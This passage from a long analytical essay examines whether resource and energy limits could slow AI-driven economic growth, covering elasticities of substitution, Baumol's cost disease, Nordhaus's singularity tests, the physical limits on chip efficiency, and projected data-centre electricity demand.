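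With an elasticity of 0.5, the exponent is −1, so halving the resource relative to the other inputs doubles its income relative to theirs. If the resource started with 5% of income and the other inputs with 95%, the ratio becomes 10 to 95, and the resource's share rises to about 9.5%. Its price relative to theirs quadruples, because half the quantity earns twice the income.

This table shows what happens to a resource that starts with a 5% share when its supply falls and the other inputs stay the same:

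| Elasticity of substitution | Share after supply halves | Loss of output | Share after supply falls by 90% | Loss of output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.6% | 3% | 1.6% | 7% |
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 5% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 9.5% | 5% | 34% | 31% |
| 0.3 | 21% | 8% | 92% | 65% |

The original 5% share is a fair guide to the damage from a moderate shortage but a very poor guide to the damage from a severe one. If supply halves, output falls by 3% to 8%, whatever the elasticity. If supply falls by 90%, the loss could be from 7% to 65%, depending on the elasticity.

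Nobody knows which row applies to such a large cut, because economists estimate elasticities from much smaller changes. Even the oil crises of the 1970s removed only a few per cent of the world's supply. *Comment on Barnett 2025* raises the same problem for a forecast of AI's effect on output. In that forecast, the remote workforce grows 1,000-fold, which raises output 300-fold if the elasticity is 10 but only 1.5- to 3-fold if it is 0.5. According to the comment, an elasticity can be high for small changes and then fall quickly as bottlenecks appear. The elasticity for a resource could fall in the same way, since people make the easy savings first.

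Petrol is a real example of the effect. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, studied how US consumers shifted their spending among a dozen well-measured groups of goods as relative prices changed. The shift towards goods with rising prices slowed the growth of consumption by about 0.1 percentage points a year. Without petrol, the figure was only 0.015 points. Drivers kept buying petrol when it became expensive, so it took a larger share of their budgets.

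Food works the same way, because people have to eat. A household that spends 15% of its income on food would spend 27% if the price doubled and it bought a tenth less, leaving 14% less money for everything else. Spending on computing could fall further. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* uses income elasticities from 1.6 to 3.5, meaning that demand for AI grows 1.6% to 3.5% when income grows 1%. If these figures also held for falling incomes, a 14% cut would reduce demand for AI by 22% to 41%. Price-performance gains of 40% a year would make up for that in roughly 9 to 19 months.

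This calculation leaves out companies, which buy most information technology (77% in the United States in 2002, by Nordhaus's count). Some would respond to a crisis by buying more computing to save labour or fuel. Households also differ greatly. A poor family that spends half its income on food cannot pay double for it and has to eat less. Such families buy very little computing, so a food crisis could be a disaster for them but barely affect sales of AI chips.

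### The dispute over replacing resources

Economists have argued since the 1970s about whether capital and technology can replace natural resources. In 1974, Robert Solow and Joseph Stiglitz published models of an exhaustible resource that assumed an elasticity of substitution of one. Solow showed that an economy could then keep consumption constant forever, even without technical progress, if its population stayed constant and capital earned a larger share of income than the resource did. It would use less of the resource every year and make up for this with more machines.

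Stiglitz added technical progress and a growing population. In his model, consumption per person can last if the rate of technical progress divided by the rate of population growth is at least the resource's share of income. If that share is 5% and the population grows by 1% a year, technical progress of 0.05% a year would be enough.

Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen and his student Herman Daly thought these models were physically impossible. They distinguished the materials that flow through production from the workers and machines that transform them. A cook with a bigger kitchen can waste less flour, but cannot keep baking larger cakes from less and less flour. They argued that capital and resources mostly complement each other, and that capital is itself made of materials. In 1997 Solow replied that people could replace exhaustible resources with renewable ones, and Stiglitz replied that such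 models were meant for the next 50 or 60 years.

The dispute is about σ, the elasticity in the production function above. If it is one, enough capital can make up for any shortage of a resource except its complete absence. If it is 0.5, the resource has a 5% share and its use stays constant, output can never exceed 20 times its starting level, however much capital the economy adds. Technology can raise that ceiling by getting more output from each unit of the resource, so the outcome depends heavily on how far that efficiency can improve.

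Nordhaus compares ENIAC, an early electronic computer that needed about 55 watts for each operation per second, with a modern desktop, and finds that the power needed for the same computing speed has fallen by a factor of about ten trillion. He concludes that better technology can, at least in theory, overcome the physical limits on growth. But computing is the industry where this is easiest. A loaf of bread takes about as much flour as it did in ENIAC's day. So far, then, computing supports the view of Solow and Stiglitz, while food supports that of Georgescu-Roegen and Daly. Since a society needs both, the next question is what happens when one essential sector improves much faster than another.

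### Essential tasks that improve slowly

William Baumol studied this problem in the 1960s. Playing a string quartet takes as many people and as much time as it did two centuries ago, while factories have become far more productive. Musicians' wages still have to keep up with wages elsewhere, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying both, a growing share of their spending goes to the sector that improves least, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

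Nordhaus gives a formula for two sectors, information and handicrafts, whose productivity grows at rates h₁ and h₂. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes each year at the rate

(σ − 1)(h₁ − h₂),

where σ now measures how readily consumers replace one product with the other. If information improves by 10% a year, handicrafts do not improve and σ is 1.25, the ratio rises by 2.5% a year. Information eventually dominates spending, and the whole economy grows faster and faster. If σ is 0.5, the ratio falls by 5% a year, and growth slows towards the rate of the handicrafts.

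Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. In their model, production requires every task, and machines gradually take over more of them. Tasks that remain hard to improve can hold back the whole economy, though growth could still explode if AI automated all the work of producing both goods and ideas.

A newer model puts numbers on this. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, ask how much richer the United States would become if machines could do certain tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

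(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

Software accounts for about 2% of the US economy. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, infinite software would make the country only about 2% richer. Infinite productivity in all cognitive work, estimated at a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth if the elasticity is 0.3, the source's preferred value. But the result depends heavily on the elasticity, and at 0.75 output would more than triple.

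They also consider an economy in which 5% of tasks can never be automated. Even if machines become infinitely good at the rest, output rises only by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), which is 3.6 when the elasticity σ is 0.3. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks. They have in mind work such as running a kindergarten, but the formula also applies to a fixed supply of farmland with a 5% share.

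Some historical evidence supports this. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Charles Jones's remark that a desk computer today is roughly 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. US income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year. Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) shows that information technology has accounted for only a few per cent of US output since 1985, because falling prices have offset the growth in quantity.

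The AI boom fits this pattern less well, because spending on computing is now rising rapidly too. This could mean that demand for computing is more elastic than it used to be, or only that AI has new uses and companies are rushing to build for them.

### Nordhaus's tests

Nordhaus defines an economic singularity as a point after which improvements in computing make the whole economy grow rapidly, and his forecasts use a threshold of 20% growth a year. His main theoretical finding is that growth accelerates if information can easily replace other inputs or other goods. Otherwise, further progress in computing eventually makes no difference to the economy. In a simulation with an elasticity of substitution of 1.25 and capital that improves by 10% a year, growth takes off after about 70 years.

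He then looked for signs of this in US data. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) continues the work with 12 indicators, some based on a later version of his list.

| Sign of a singularity | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford Digital Economy Lab, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that get cheaper | No | No test |
| Productivity growth accelerates | No | Neutral |
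| Capital's share of income rises | Yes, but about a century away | Strong evidence |
| Prices of capital goods fall faster and faster | No | No test |
| Capital grows much faster than output | No | No test |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Yes, but more than a century away | Mild to strong evidence |
| Wage growth accelerates | No | No test |

The lab rates two of its indicators as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild, six as neutral and none as decisive. The two strong results need some caution because the lab compares recent data with a trend that it holds flat after 2010, so an old upward trend counts as evidence simply by continuing. Growth in total energy use is close to its historical average, while growth in electricity generation is slightly above it.

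Nordhaus's dates are much weaker than his yes-or-no results. He obtained them by extending trends that end in 2012 or 2013, and an explosion of growth is by definition a break in trend. His tests also measure the effect of computing on the economy, not the growth of computing itself. Computing grew exponentially through decades when most of his signs of a singularity were absent. By his figures, the cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year from 1940 to 2012.

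### Models in which compute drives growth

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reaches the opposite conclusion from Jones and Tonetti because he assumes that AI will eventually be able to do all work. He divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as arts and crafts, does not. As compute becomes abundant, machines take over all bottleneck work, and if all work is of this kind, output becomes

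Y = A(Q + H),

where Q is total compute, H is the compute it would take to replicate all human work, and A is the output from one unit of compute. H stays roughly constant while Q grows, so in the long run output grows as fast as compute.

The main weakness here is that Restrepo assumes from the start that compute will grow. He takes the world's capacity to be about 10^21 operations per second and cites an estimate that it could reach 10^54. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, object that rare earths and other scarce inputs could still limit growth. Restrepo's result requires AI to replace materials, space and energy as well as labour. Thompson and colleagues also doubt that compute will keep growing as it has. The price-performance of ordinary processors improved by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004, but only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. AI chips have since improved much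 faster, though Thompson and colleagues expect them to meet the same limits.

Restrepo argues that AI cannot reduce workers' total wages, because they could always set up a separate zone without it and produce what they did before. He concedes that this argument fails if production also needs other finite resources, since people in the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. Computing would then draw land and energy away from everyone else, the opposite of the diversion Reitan feared. Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of both, and that wages and income from land would still rise combined. Workers who own no land could still be worse off, because the combined total can rise while wages fall.

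Bara (2025), in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model*, adds physical bottlenecks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that machines find movement and perception harder than logic and mathematics. Bara assumes that some essential physical tasks will always need people. If these tasks earn a share β of income, and the elasticity between physical and cognitive work is one, output grows at the rate

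(1 − β) × growth of compute + β × (growth of labour + growth of its productivity).

In his example, with β at one half, compute grows by about 22% a year. Machines take over the cognitive task after 11.5 years and the physical task, which needs ten million times as much compute, after about 92 years. If compute grew 2.5-fold a year, as it does today, machines would reach the same thresholds after about 2.5 and 20 years. Even a very large gap in difficulty does not delay automation for long if compute keeps growing exponentially, so the bottleneck in his model is permanent only if some tasks cannot be done with any amount of compute.

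Neither Restrepo nor Bara treats land or energy as a separate input to production, but Bara's formula shows how a fixed supply of land would affect growth. If land earns 5% of income, compute earns the rest, and compute grows by 20% a year, the result depends on the elasticity of substitution between them. With an elasticity of one, output still grows by 19% a year. With an elasticity of 0.5, growth slows toward zero as output approaches 20 times its starting level. Economists who disagree about whether AI will cause explosive growth often disagree mainly about this elasticity. Human work plays a similar role in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), where long-run growth follows compute under full automation, but the remaining human work limits output if automation is only partial.

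### Does computing stop growing, or only its effect?

A shortage could limit the effect of computing on the economy or the growth of computing itself. The two are easy to confuse because both look like the end of a boom. In the first case, computers keep getting better and more numerous, but slow progress in food, housing or care for the sick holds back total output. In the second, the number of computations stops rising. Baumol's argument and the model by Jones and Tonetti concern the first case, while Reitan's argument depends on the second.

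Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, gives reasons to expect the second as well. He argues that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the improvement of AI, and that better hardware requires mines, factories and power plants, which nobody can suddenly build thousands of times faster. The argument is strong against an intelligence explosion, which is his target, but it applies less to ordinary exponential growth, which allows years to build a mine or a power plant. Such bottlenecks have often made the expansion of computing slow and expensive, but they have not stopped it so far.

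Rising costs are a more likely way for growth to slow. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026), compute uses up goods that people could otherwise consume, and each extra unit takes more of them than the last. The total cost of an amount of compute X is proportional to

X^(1+1/η) / κ^(1/η),

where κ is the scale of the infrastructure and η here measures how easily the supply of compute expands when its price rises. If η is one and the infrastructure stays the same, doubling compute takes four times as many goods. If the infrastructure doubles too, the cost only doubles. A shortage that delays power lines or chip factories therefore makes every further expansion more expensive, and buyers stop when the extra computation is no longer worth its price.

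The first outcome can also lead to the second. Suppose that other essential goods hold back the economy, and that demand for computing has an elasticity of 0.5. If computation gets 35% cheaper each year, people buy about 24% more of it but spend about 19% less on it. Computing still grows exponentially, but the industry has less money every year for research and new factories. That is a problem because chips have become much harder to improve. Thorstad cites an estimate that the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and that Moore's law continued only because companies put vastly more people and money into it. If their revenue shrank, computation would get cheaper more slowly, and its use would grow more slowly too.

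## How far can computing grow without using more energy?

In chapter 9 of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil answers what he calls the "criticism from Malthus", the objection that exponential growth always runs out of resources. His example of such growth is the rabbits that overran Australia until the land could feed no more of them. He accepts that computing must also reach a limit some day, but he thinks the limit is extremely remote because computing one bit takes "vanishingly small" amounts of matter and energy. Alan's blog post *Responses to contrarianism in AI* reprints the passage.

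He supports this with an estimate for the best possible one-kilogram computer. It would have about 10^25 atoms and store 10^27 bits, and each bit could change 10^15 times a second, which gives 10^42 calculations per second. By his count, that is 10^16 times the computing power of all biological brains. He puts the capacity of the whole solar system at 10^70 calculations per second or more.

This is broadly right as a claim about physics, since no known law sets a limit anywhere near today's computers. But the estimate describes what is physically possible, and nobody knows how to build, power or cool such a machine. Chip factories need electricity, very pure water and thousands of engineers. Kurzweil expected nanotechnology to make manufacturing use far less energy, and to provide solar panels cheap enough to meet all the world's energy needs in 2030. That technology hasn't arrived, so his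 answer about resources depends on a second forecast that is not on track. He also leaves out the rest of the economy, which could still compete with computing for engineers.

### Power is computation divided by efficiency

The power that computers draw equals the operations they perform per second divided by the operations they perform per joule, the energy of one watt for one second. From one year to the next, therefore,

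growth factor of power = growth factor of computation / growth factor of energy efficiency.

Computing can keep growing on a constant supply of power if energy efficiency improves at the same rate. But installed AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40% a year. At those rates, power use grows about 2.4-fold a year (3.3 ÷ 1.4). If compute grew at the slower pace of chip sales since 2024, 2.5-fold a year, power use would grow about 1.8-fold a year.

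These two rates come from different datasets. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* counts the peak 8-bit operations of all chips sold. The 40% comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), which tracks the best chips' performance on 16-bit numbers. A chip with better 8-bit circuits would raise the first figure without affecting the second. Buyers also don't always get the best chip. In Epoch AI's sales data, Google's TPU v6e delivers 2.4 H100 equivalents per kilowatt, and the H100 delivers 1.4. The H20, which Nvidia weakened to meet US export rules for China, delivers less than 0.4.

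The answer changes little when both rates come from the same source. According to Epoch AI, the leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold a year in performance and twofold in power, an efficiency gain of 25%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* reports that OpenAI's power grew from 0.2 to 1.9 gigawatts in the two years from the end of 2023, while its chips grew from 103,000 to 1.7 million H100 equivalents. That implies an efficiency gain of about 32% a year, but the evidence is weaker because Epoch AI calculated the chip numbers from the power that OpenAI disclosed. The record data centres imply 43%. If efficiency improves by 25% to 43% a year, a 3.3-fold annual rise in computation means power grows 2.3- to 2.6-fold a year.

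### Koomey's law and the flat decade

Computing's energy efficiency used to improve faster. In 2011, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and three co-authors found that computations per kilowatt-hour had doubled about every 1.6 years since the first electronic computers, a trend now known as Koomey's law. In *Electronic Design*, Koomey and Samuel Naffziger of the chip company AMD put the total gain from the mid-1940s to 2000 at more than ten-billion-fold. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that the doubling time then lengthened to 2.6 years. At that pace, efficiency would have grown less than two-million-fold between the mid-1940s and 2000.

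Koomey attributes the slowdown to the end of Dennard scaling. Until about 2000, engineers could lower a transistor's voltage every time they made it smaller, which saved a lot of energy because the energy of a switch rises with the square of the voltage. But at very low voltages, transistors leak current even when they are off, so engineers had to stop lowering the voltage as quickly. Prieto, Prieto and Escobar (2024), in *Evolution of Computing Energy Efficiency*, found that the energy efficiency of supercomputers doubled every 2.29 years between 2008 and 2023. Performance doubled every 1.85 years, so their power use must have grown by about 7% a year.

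For a while, data centres did much more computing with little more electricity. *A New and Improved Moore's Law* (MIT Technology Review, 2011) reports that their electricity use worldwide doubled between 2000 and 2005 and rose another 56% by 2010. *Our article on changes in data center electricity use* (Koomey, 2020) summarises a study in *Science*, led by Eric Masanet, which found that electricity use rose only 6% between 2010 and 2018, from 194 to 205 terawatt-hours. Over the same period, the number of "compute instances" (programs that each run as if they had a computer to themselves) rose 6.5-fold.

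Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, give three reasons:

- Manufacturers made servers and storage drives more efficient. The energy needed to store a terabyte fell almost tenfold.
- Virtualisation software let many applications share one server. Previously a server often ran a single application and spent much of its time idle, still drawing power. The number of servers grew by only 30%.
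- Companies moved their work from small server rooms to very large data centres with better cooling.

The first of these can continue for as long as chips improve, but the other two were mostly one-off gains. A server that is busy all day has no idle time left to fill, and a company can leave its inefficient server room only once. Cooling and other overheads are usually measured by power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total power divided by the power that reaches its computers, which cannot fall below 1. PUE fell by a quarter between 2010 and 2018, but Uptime Institute's *Mapping PUE trends by data center region, age and size* (2025) found it roughly stable since then. Uptime Institute's *The growing PUE advantage of larger data centers* (2026) gives an average of 1.52, and 1.3 or lower for large new sites. Eliminating all overheads at a site with a PUE of 1.3 would improve its efficiency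 by as much as about nine months of progress in chips.

Masanet's team thought in 2020 that the remaining efficiency savings could absorb one more doubling of demand, which would have taken about three years at the pace of the 2010s. Masanet and Lei also warned that AI might raise demand faster than efficiency improved, and it did. Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape* estimates that data centres' electricity use has grown 12% a year since 2017, reaching 415 terawatt-hours in 2024.

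It is less certain than these figures suggest that data centres' energy use stayed flat in the 2010s, because nobody meters the world's data centres and the totals come from models. *How much energy do data centers use?* compares Masanet's estimate of 196 terawatt-hours for 2020 with an estimate of 400 from a group it describes as equally credible. If the higher estimate is right, use grew strongly in the 2010s. I still trust the direction of Masanet's result, because the large efficiency gains behind it are well documented, but I don't trust the 6% figure.

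The table applies the identity to each of these cases. Its first row comes from *Energetics of the brain and AI*, a collection of blog posts written when Koomey's original law still seemed to hold.

| Machines | Computation, per year | Efficiency, per year | Power, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| General-purpose computers (*Energetics of the brain and AI*) | 1.58-fold | 1.55-fold | 1.02-fold |
| Data centres, 2010–2018 (Koomey) | 1.26-fold | 1.25-fold | 1.01-fold |
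| Supercomputers, 2008–2023 (Prieto and colleagues) | 1.45-fold | 1.35-fold | 1.07-fold |
| Leading AI supercomputers, 2019–2025 (Epoch AI) | 2.5-fold | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| All AI chips since 2022 (Epoch AI) | 3.3-fold | 1.4-fold | 2.4-fold |

Efficiency has improved by 25% to 55% a year in every row. The growth rate of computation (first column) has changed much more, rising far above any rate that efficiency has matched.

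### How much further can chips improve?

Kurzweil's "vanishingly small" energy has an exact minimum for ordinary computers. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least this much heat:

E = kT ln 2.

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature (300 kelvin), E is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules. Before erasure the bit could have been in either of two states, and afterwards it can be in only one. Under the second law of thermodynamics, that disorder cannot vanish, so it has to leave the chip as heat.

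An H100 draws 700 watts and performs about 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers. Each operation therefore uses 7 × 10^-13 joules, about 250 million times the Landauer limit for erasing one bit. But one operation erases many bits. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that even a well-designed chip must switch 30 to 3,000 transistors for one 4-bit operation, and that this number rises with the square of the number of bits. A 16-bit operation would then require roughly 500 to 50,000 transistor switches. If each switch erases one bit, the H100 uses between 5,000 and 500,000 times the limit.

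At 40% a year from the H100, which went on sale in 2022, chips would close that gap between 2047 and 2061. Older forecasts overlap with this range, though they are based on efficiency continuing to double every 1.57 years. *Energetics of the brain and AI* gives a date of around 2048 for computers to reach the limit, and *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives a range of 2031 to 2076.

Chips of the present type will probably stop improving sooner. Nearly all processors use a transistor technology called CMOS, and Ho and colleagues calculate its minimum energy per operation as

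E = Q × N + C × L × N × V².

Q is the energy of one transistor switch and N is the number of switches. For the wires, C is the capacitance per unit of length (the charge stored per volt), L is the average length and V is the voltage. A transistor that held its state with only the Landauer energy would keep flipping at random, so reliable switching takes perhaps 10 to 100 times as much. The wires are a harder problem, because every operation has to charge some of them and their capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed since 2007. Lowering the voltage would help most, but Ho and colleagues doubt that practical chips can go below about 0.1 volts, compared with 0.7 today.

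The central estimate is that CMOS can become about 207 times as efficient as the H100. The standard deviation is a factor of five, so anything from 40 to 1,000 times is plausible. If efficiency improves by 40% a year, CMOS would reach the central estimate 16 years after the H100, around 2038. Kurzweil's estimates allow far larger gains, but only because they include technologies that don't exist yet.

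If the power supply stayed constant, conventional chips could eventually do about 200 times as much computing as the H100 generation did. But at 2.5-fold a year, installed compute will grow 200-fold in less than six years, while efficiency will take 16 years to improve that much.

Ho and colleagues point out that once efficiency stops improving, the price of electricity sets a minimum price for computation, however cheap the chips become. That minimum would still be low by today's standards. Training GPT-6 Astra took 940 septillion calculations. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity to run the chips for that many calculations would cost about $18 million on H100s at their peak efficiency, and $90,000 at the CMOS limit. The data centre's full electricity bill would be about 2.5 times as large, because chips account for only about 40% of the power used in AI data centres.

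### Reversible computing

Landauer's principle applies only to operations that destroy information. An AND gate does this because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so the pair can't be recovered from that output. A logically reversible gate keeps enough information to reconstruct its inputs, so the principle sets no minimum on the energy it uses. According to Kurzweil, a computer built from such gates would need energy only to transmit results and correct errors, and would recycle the rest. *Energetics of the brain and AI* adds that new memory must be erased before its first use, which also takes energy.

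Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits also recover it. Ordinary chips charge a wire abruptly and then throw the charge away. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage slowly and returns most of the energy to the supply. Its loss per operation is roughly proportional to its speed, so running it ten times slower cuts the loss about tenfold, but doing the same work in the same time then takes ten times as many circuits.

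At present this costs far more than it saves. Suppose a conventional computation costs $90 in hardware and $10 in electricity. A reversible version at a tenth of the speed would save $9 of electricity but add $810 of hardware. It would also need more chip factories and materials, so it would ease an energy shortage but worsen other shortages. Reversible computing becomes more worthwhile as hardware gets cheaper, and it would be much more worthwhile if CMOS efficiency stalled while power remained scarce.

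Reversible computing has made modest progress so far. Vaire Computing, a start-up, made a test chip in 2025 that recovers part of its energy, and has spoken of an AI processor in 2027. None of the chips in Epoch AI's sales data is reversible. Ho and colleagues exclude reversible computing from their estimate because it would require substantially redesigning present chips. They also exclude optical, analogue and spin-based computing, any of which might become the next paradigm in Kurzweil's sense. At the present rate, chips will reach the CMOS limit in about 12 years, which leaves little time to turn a laboratory technique into an industry.

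### Better algorithms and the rebound effect

A better algorithm gets the same result from fewer operations, so it saves energy without any change to the chip. Li's measurements in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* show that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of raw capacity therefore did about 1.8 times as much useful work, through better software and probably also better-balanced hardware. Combined with the 40% gain from chips, that is about 2.5 times as much work per joule.

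For a fixed task, the gains are even larger. The International Energy Agency (IEA) found that the energy used per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy, and the trade publication Enlit quotes the agency's figure of at least tenfold a year. This fits Roodman's finding that the price of a fixed capability falls 13-fold a year. Total electricity use is rising nonetheless. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports a 17% increase for all data centres that year, and Enlit reports a 50% increase for those focused on AI.

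If energy per task fell tenfold and total energy rose by half, people must have run the equivalent of 15 times as many tasks. Part of that increase comes from new users, and the rest from heavier use. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, reports that ChatGPT went from 50 million weekly users in 2023 to about a billion in June 2026. Ostrovsky also estimates that a 100-word question to a free chatbot takes 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy spent on developing the model. *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* cites IEA estimates of 1.1 watt-hours for a standard request to an AI agent and about 50 for one that involves reasoning, counting only the energy used by the chips. If one in 80 of those chatbot questions were replaced by an agent request that involves reasoning, the average energy per request would double.

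Agents use so much energy because they work in many steps. Mytton (2026), in *AI data center energy in 2026*, describes how software breaks a problem into a long series of searches, checks and calls to the model. At each step, the model has to go through everything it has done so far. The user in Skeptical Science's *The real energy use of agentic AI* (2026) found that his coding agent had processed 3.2 billion tokens, or fragments of words, in eight weeks. He saw about 0.4% of that text.

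When efficiency makes something cheaper, people use more of it, which is known as the rebound effect. William Stanley Jevons described it in 1865, when better steam engines were increasing Britain's use of coal. In computing, savings on electricity alone cause very little rebound, because electricity is a small part of the cost. If electricity is a tenth of the cost, halving it makes computation only 5% cheaper. Better algorithms cause more rebound, because they reduce the need for chips as well as power, and so lower nearly every part of a task's cost.

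If the price of a task falls by a factor p, the energy per task falls by a factor e, and ε is the price elasticity of demand, then total energy use changes by a factor of

p^ε / e.

If the price falls 13-fold and the energy per unit of use falls tenfold, a price elasticity of demand of 0.7 would cut total energy use by 40%, and one of 1.2 would more than double it. The actual rise of 50% corresponds to an elasticity of about 1.06, so demand only has to be slightly elastic for better algorithms to raise energy use. The rebound may not have caused all of the growth, because models also became capable of new things in 2025, and people might have used them far more even at the old prices. One year of data is not enough to separate the effect of lower prices from that of new capabilities.

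The 50% is also well below the 2.4-fold growth in power calculated from chip sales. Some of the difference is because the sales-based figure includes each chip at full power from the day it is sold, while the IEA estimates the electricity that data centres actually use. Chips may wait months for a grid connection, and few run at full power all the time. I doubt this explains the whole gap, and the 2.4-fold figure is probably best read as growth in potential demand.

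### Efficiency takes researchers

These gains depend on research, which has been getting harder. Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured this in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the source of the 18-fold fall in research productivity that Thorstad cites. They calculated research productivity by dividing the growth rate of transistor density by the effective number of researchers, defined as the industry's research spending divided by the wage of a skilled worker. To keep density doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014, the industry had to increase the effective number of researchers by about 7% a year.

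If the number of researchers had stayed constant from some point on, and each doubling of density had continued to make the next one harder by the same proportion, density growth would have slowed from 41% a year to 23% after ten years and 16% after twenty. Over those twenty years, density would have risen about 80-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

This makes Reitan's argument about labour stronger than his argument about energy. If shortages elsewhere kept computing from hiring more engineers, its efficiency could stop growing exponentially even if it kept all the engineers it has. Bloom and colleagues studied transistor density, and the effort needed to improve energy efficiency might rise more slowly, but the end of Dennard scaling gives little reason to think that improving it is getting easier.

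AI could do some of the work of the missing researchers. Epoch AI found that spending on coding agents by OpenAI's researchers has recently been doubling about every month. This shows that the researchers are eager to use the agents, but it is little evidence of how much faster chips or algorithms improve as a result. The agents also use some of the scarce power and chips that their work would help save.

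## Will energy supply stop the growth of computing?

Data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, 17% more than the year before, according to the IEA's April 2026 report. World demand rose 3% that year to 28,600 TWh (IEA, *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks*), so data centres used about 1.7% of the total. The agency expects them to use about 950 TWh in 2030, or around 3% of the world total.

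Most of the increase comes from AI. The IEA expects data centres built for AI to triple their electricity use by 2030. Slides by Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, show electricity use by conventional data centres growing by 40% over the same period. Combined with the totals, these growth rates imply that AI data centres used about 170 TWh in 2025 and will use about 510 TWh in 2030.

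The IEA has barely changed its projection of data centres' electricity use since 2025, because it thinks equipment shortages make faster growth unlikely before 2030. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) forecasts much faster growth. It estimates that US data centres used 192 TWh in 2024 and will use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8% of the country's electricity. This increase of 457 TWh is nearly as much as the IEA expects for the whole world between 2025 and 2030, so the two forecasts are compatible only if data centres' electricity use outside the United States almost stops growing. Part of the gap arises because Smith and colleagues start from planned shipments of chips and servers and do not consider whether the grid can power them.

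The forecast for 2030 ranges from 521 to 843 TWh, mainly because nobody knows how heavily the chips will be used. The central forecast assumes that AI servers answering users' requests will run at 20% of their computing capability, and that all AI servers draw 20% of their rated power when idle. Raising both figures to 30% adds 133 TWh, more than two thirds of what all US data centres used in 2024.

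### How long can the present rate last?

Epoch AI estimates that running every AI chip the major manufacturers had sold by the end of 2025 would take about 30 gigawatts (GW). It multiplied the number of chips of each type by their rated power, then by 2.5 to cover servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The 10 GW given earlier for roughly the same chips leaves out that equipment. The 30 GW is a peak rating. Average use by AI data centres in 2025 was lower, at 19 GW (170 TWh over the year), partly because many of the chips arrived during the year.

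Chip sales since 2022 imply that this power grows about 2.4-fold a year. The world's electricity output in 2025 was equivalent to a constant 3,260 GW. AI would need all of it after

ln(3,260/30) / ln(2.4) ≈ 5.4 years,

which is the spring of 2031. If world output meanwhile grew by 3.6% a year, the date would move by less than three months. At the slower pace of 1.8-fold a year, which matches chip sales since 2024, AI would get there in eight years.

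The conflict with other users would start much sooner. Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through 2030* reports an IEA forecast that the world will add about 1,100 TWh of electricity a year until 2030, an average of 126 GW. If their power demand grows 2.4-fold a year, AI chips running at full power would need an extra 42 GW in 2026, 101 GW in 2027 and 242 GW in 2028. In 2028, AI would therefore need more than all the electricity the world adds, leaving none for electric cars, air conditioning or new factories. At 1.8-fold growth, this would happen in 2029. Power for AI can therefore keep growing at its present rate for perhaps two or three more years.

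### A shortage of energy or a slow delivery?

The world has enough energy overall. The IEA expects solar output alone to rise by about 600 TWh in 2026, more than all data centres used in 2025. But getting a large amount of power to one site quickly is difficult. According to Works in Progress, delivering power is a far more fundamental problem for American data centres than choosing between gas, nuclear and solar. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* uses the term "speed-to-power" for how fast a site can get electricity.

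Data centres go up faster than almost everything that supplies them. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, give several of the times in this table:

| What a site needs | How long it takes | Source |
|---|---|---|
| The AI data centre itself | Under two years from empty land | Epoch AI |
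| Air permit for on-site gas generators | A year or more, even in the fastest US states | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Connection to the US grid | Years | Holbrook and colleagues |
| New power station | Easily more than five years | Holbrook and colleagues |
| Gas turbines, transformers and transmission lines | Years, on a chart that runs to six | Kauf |
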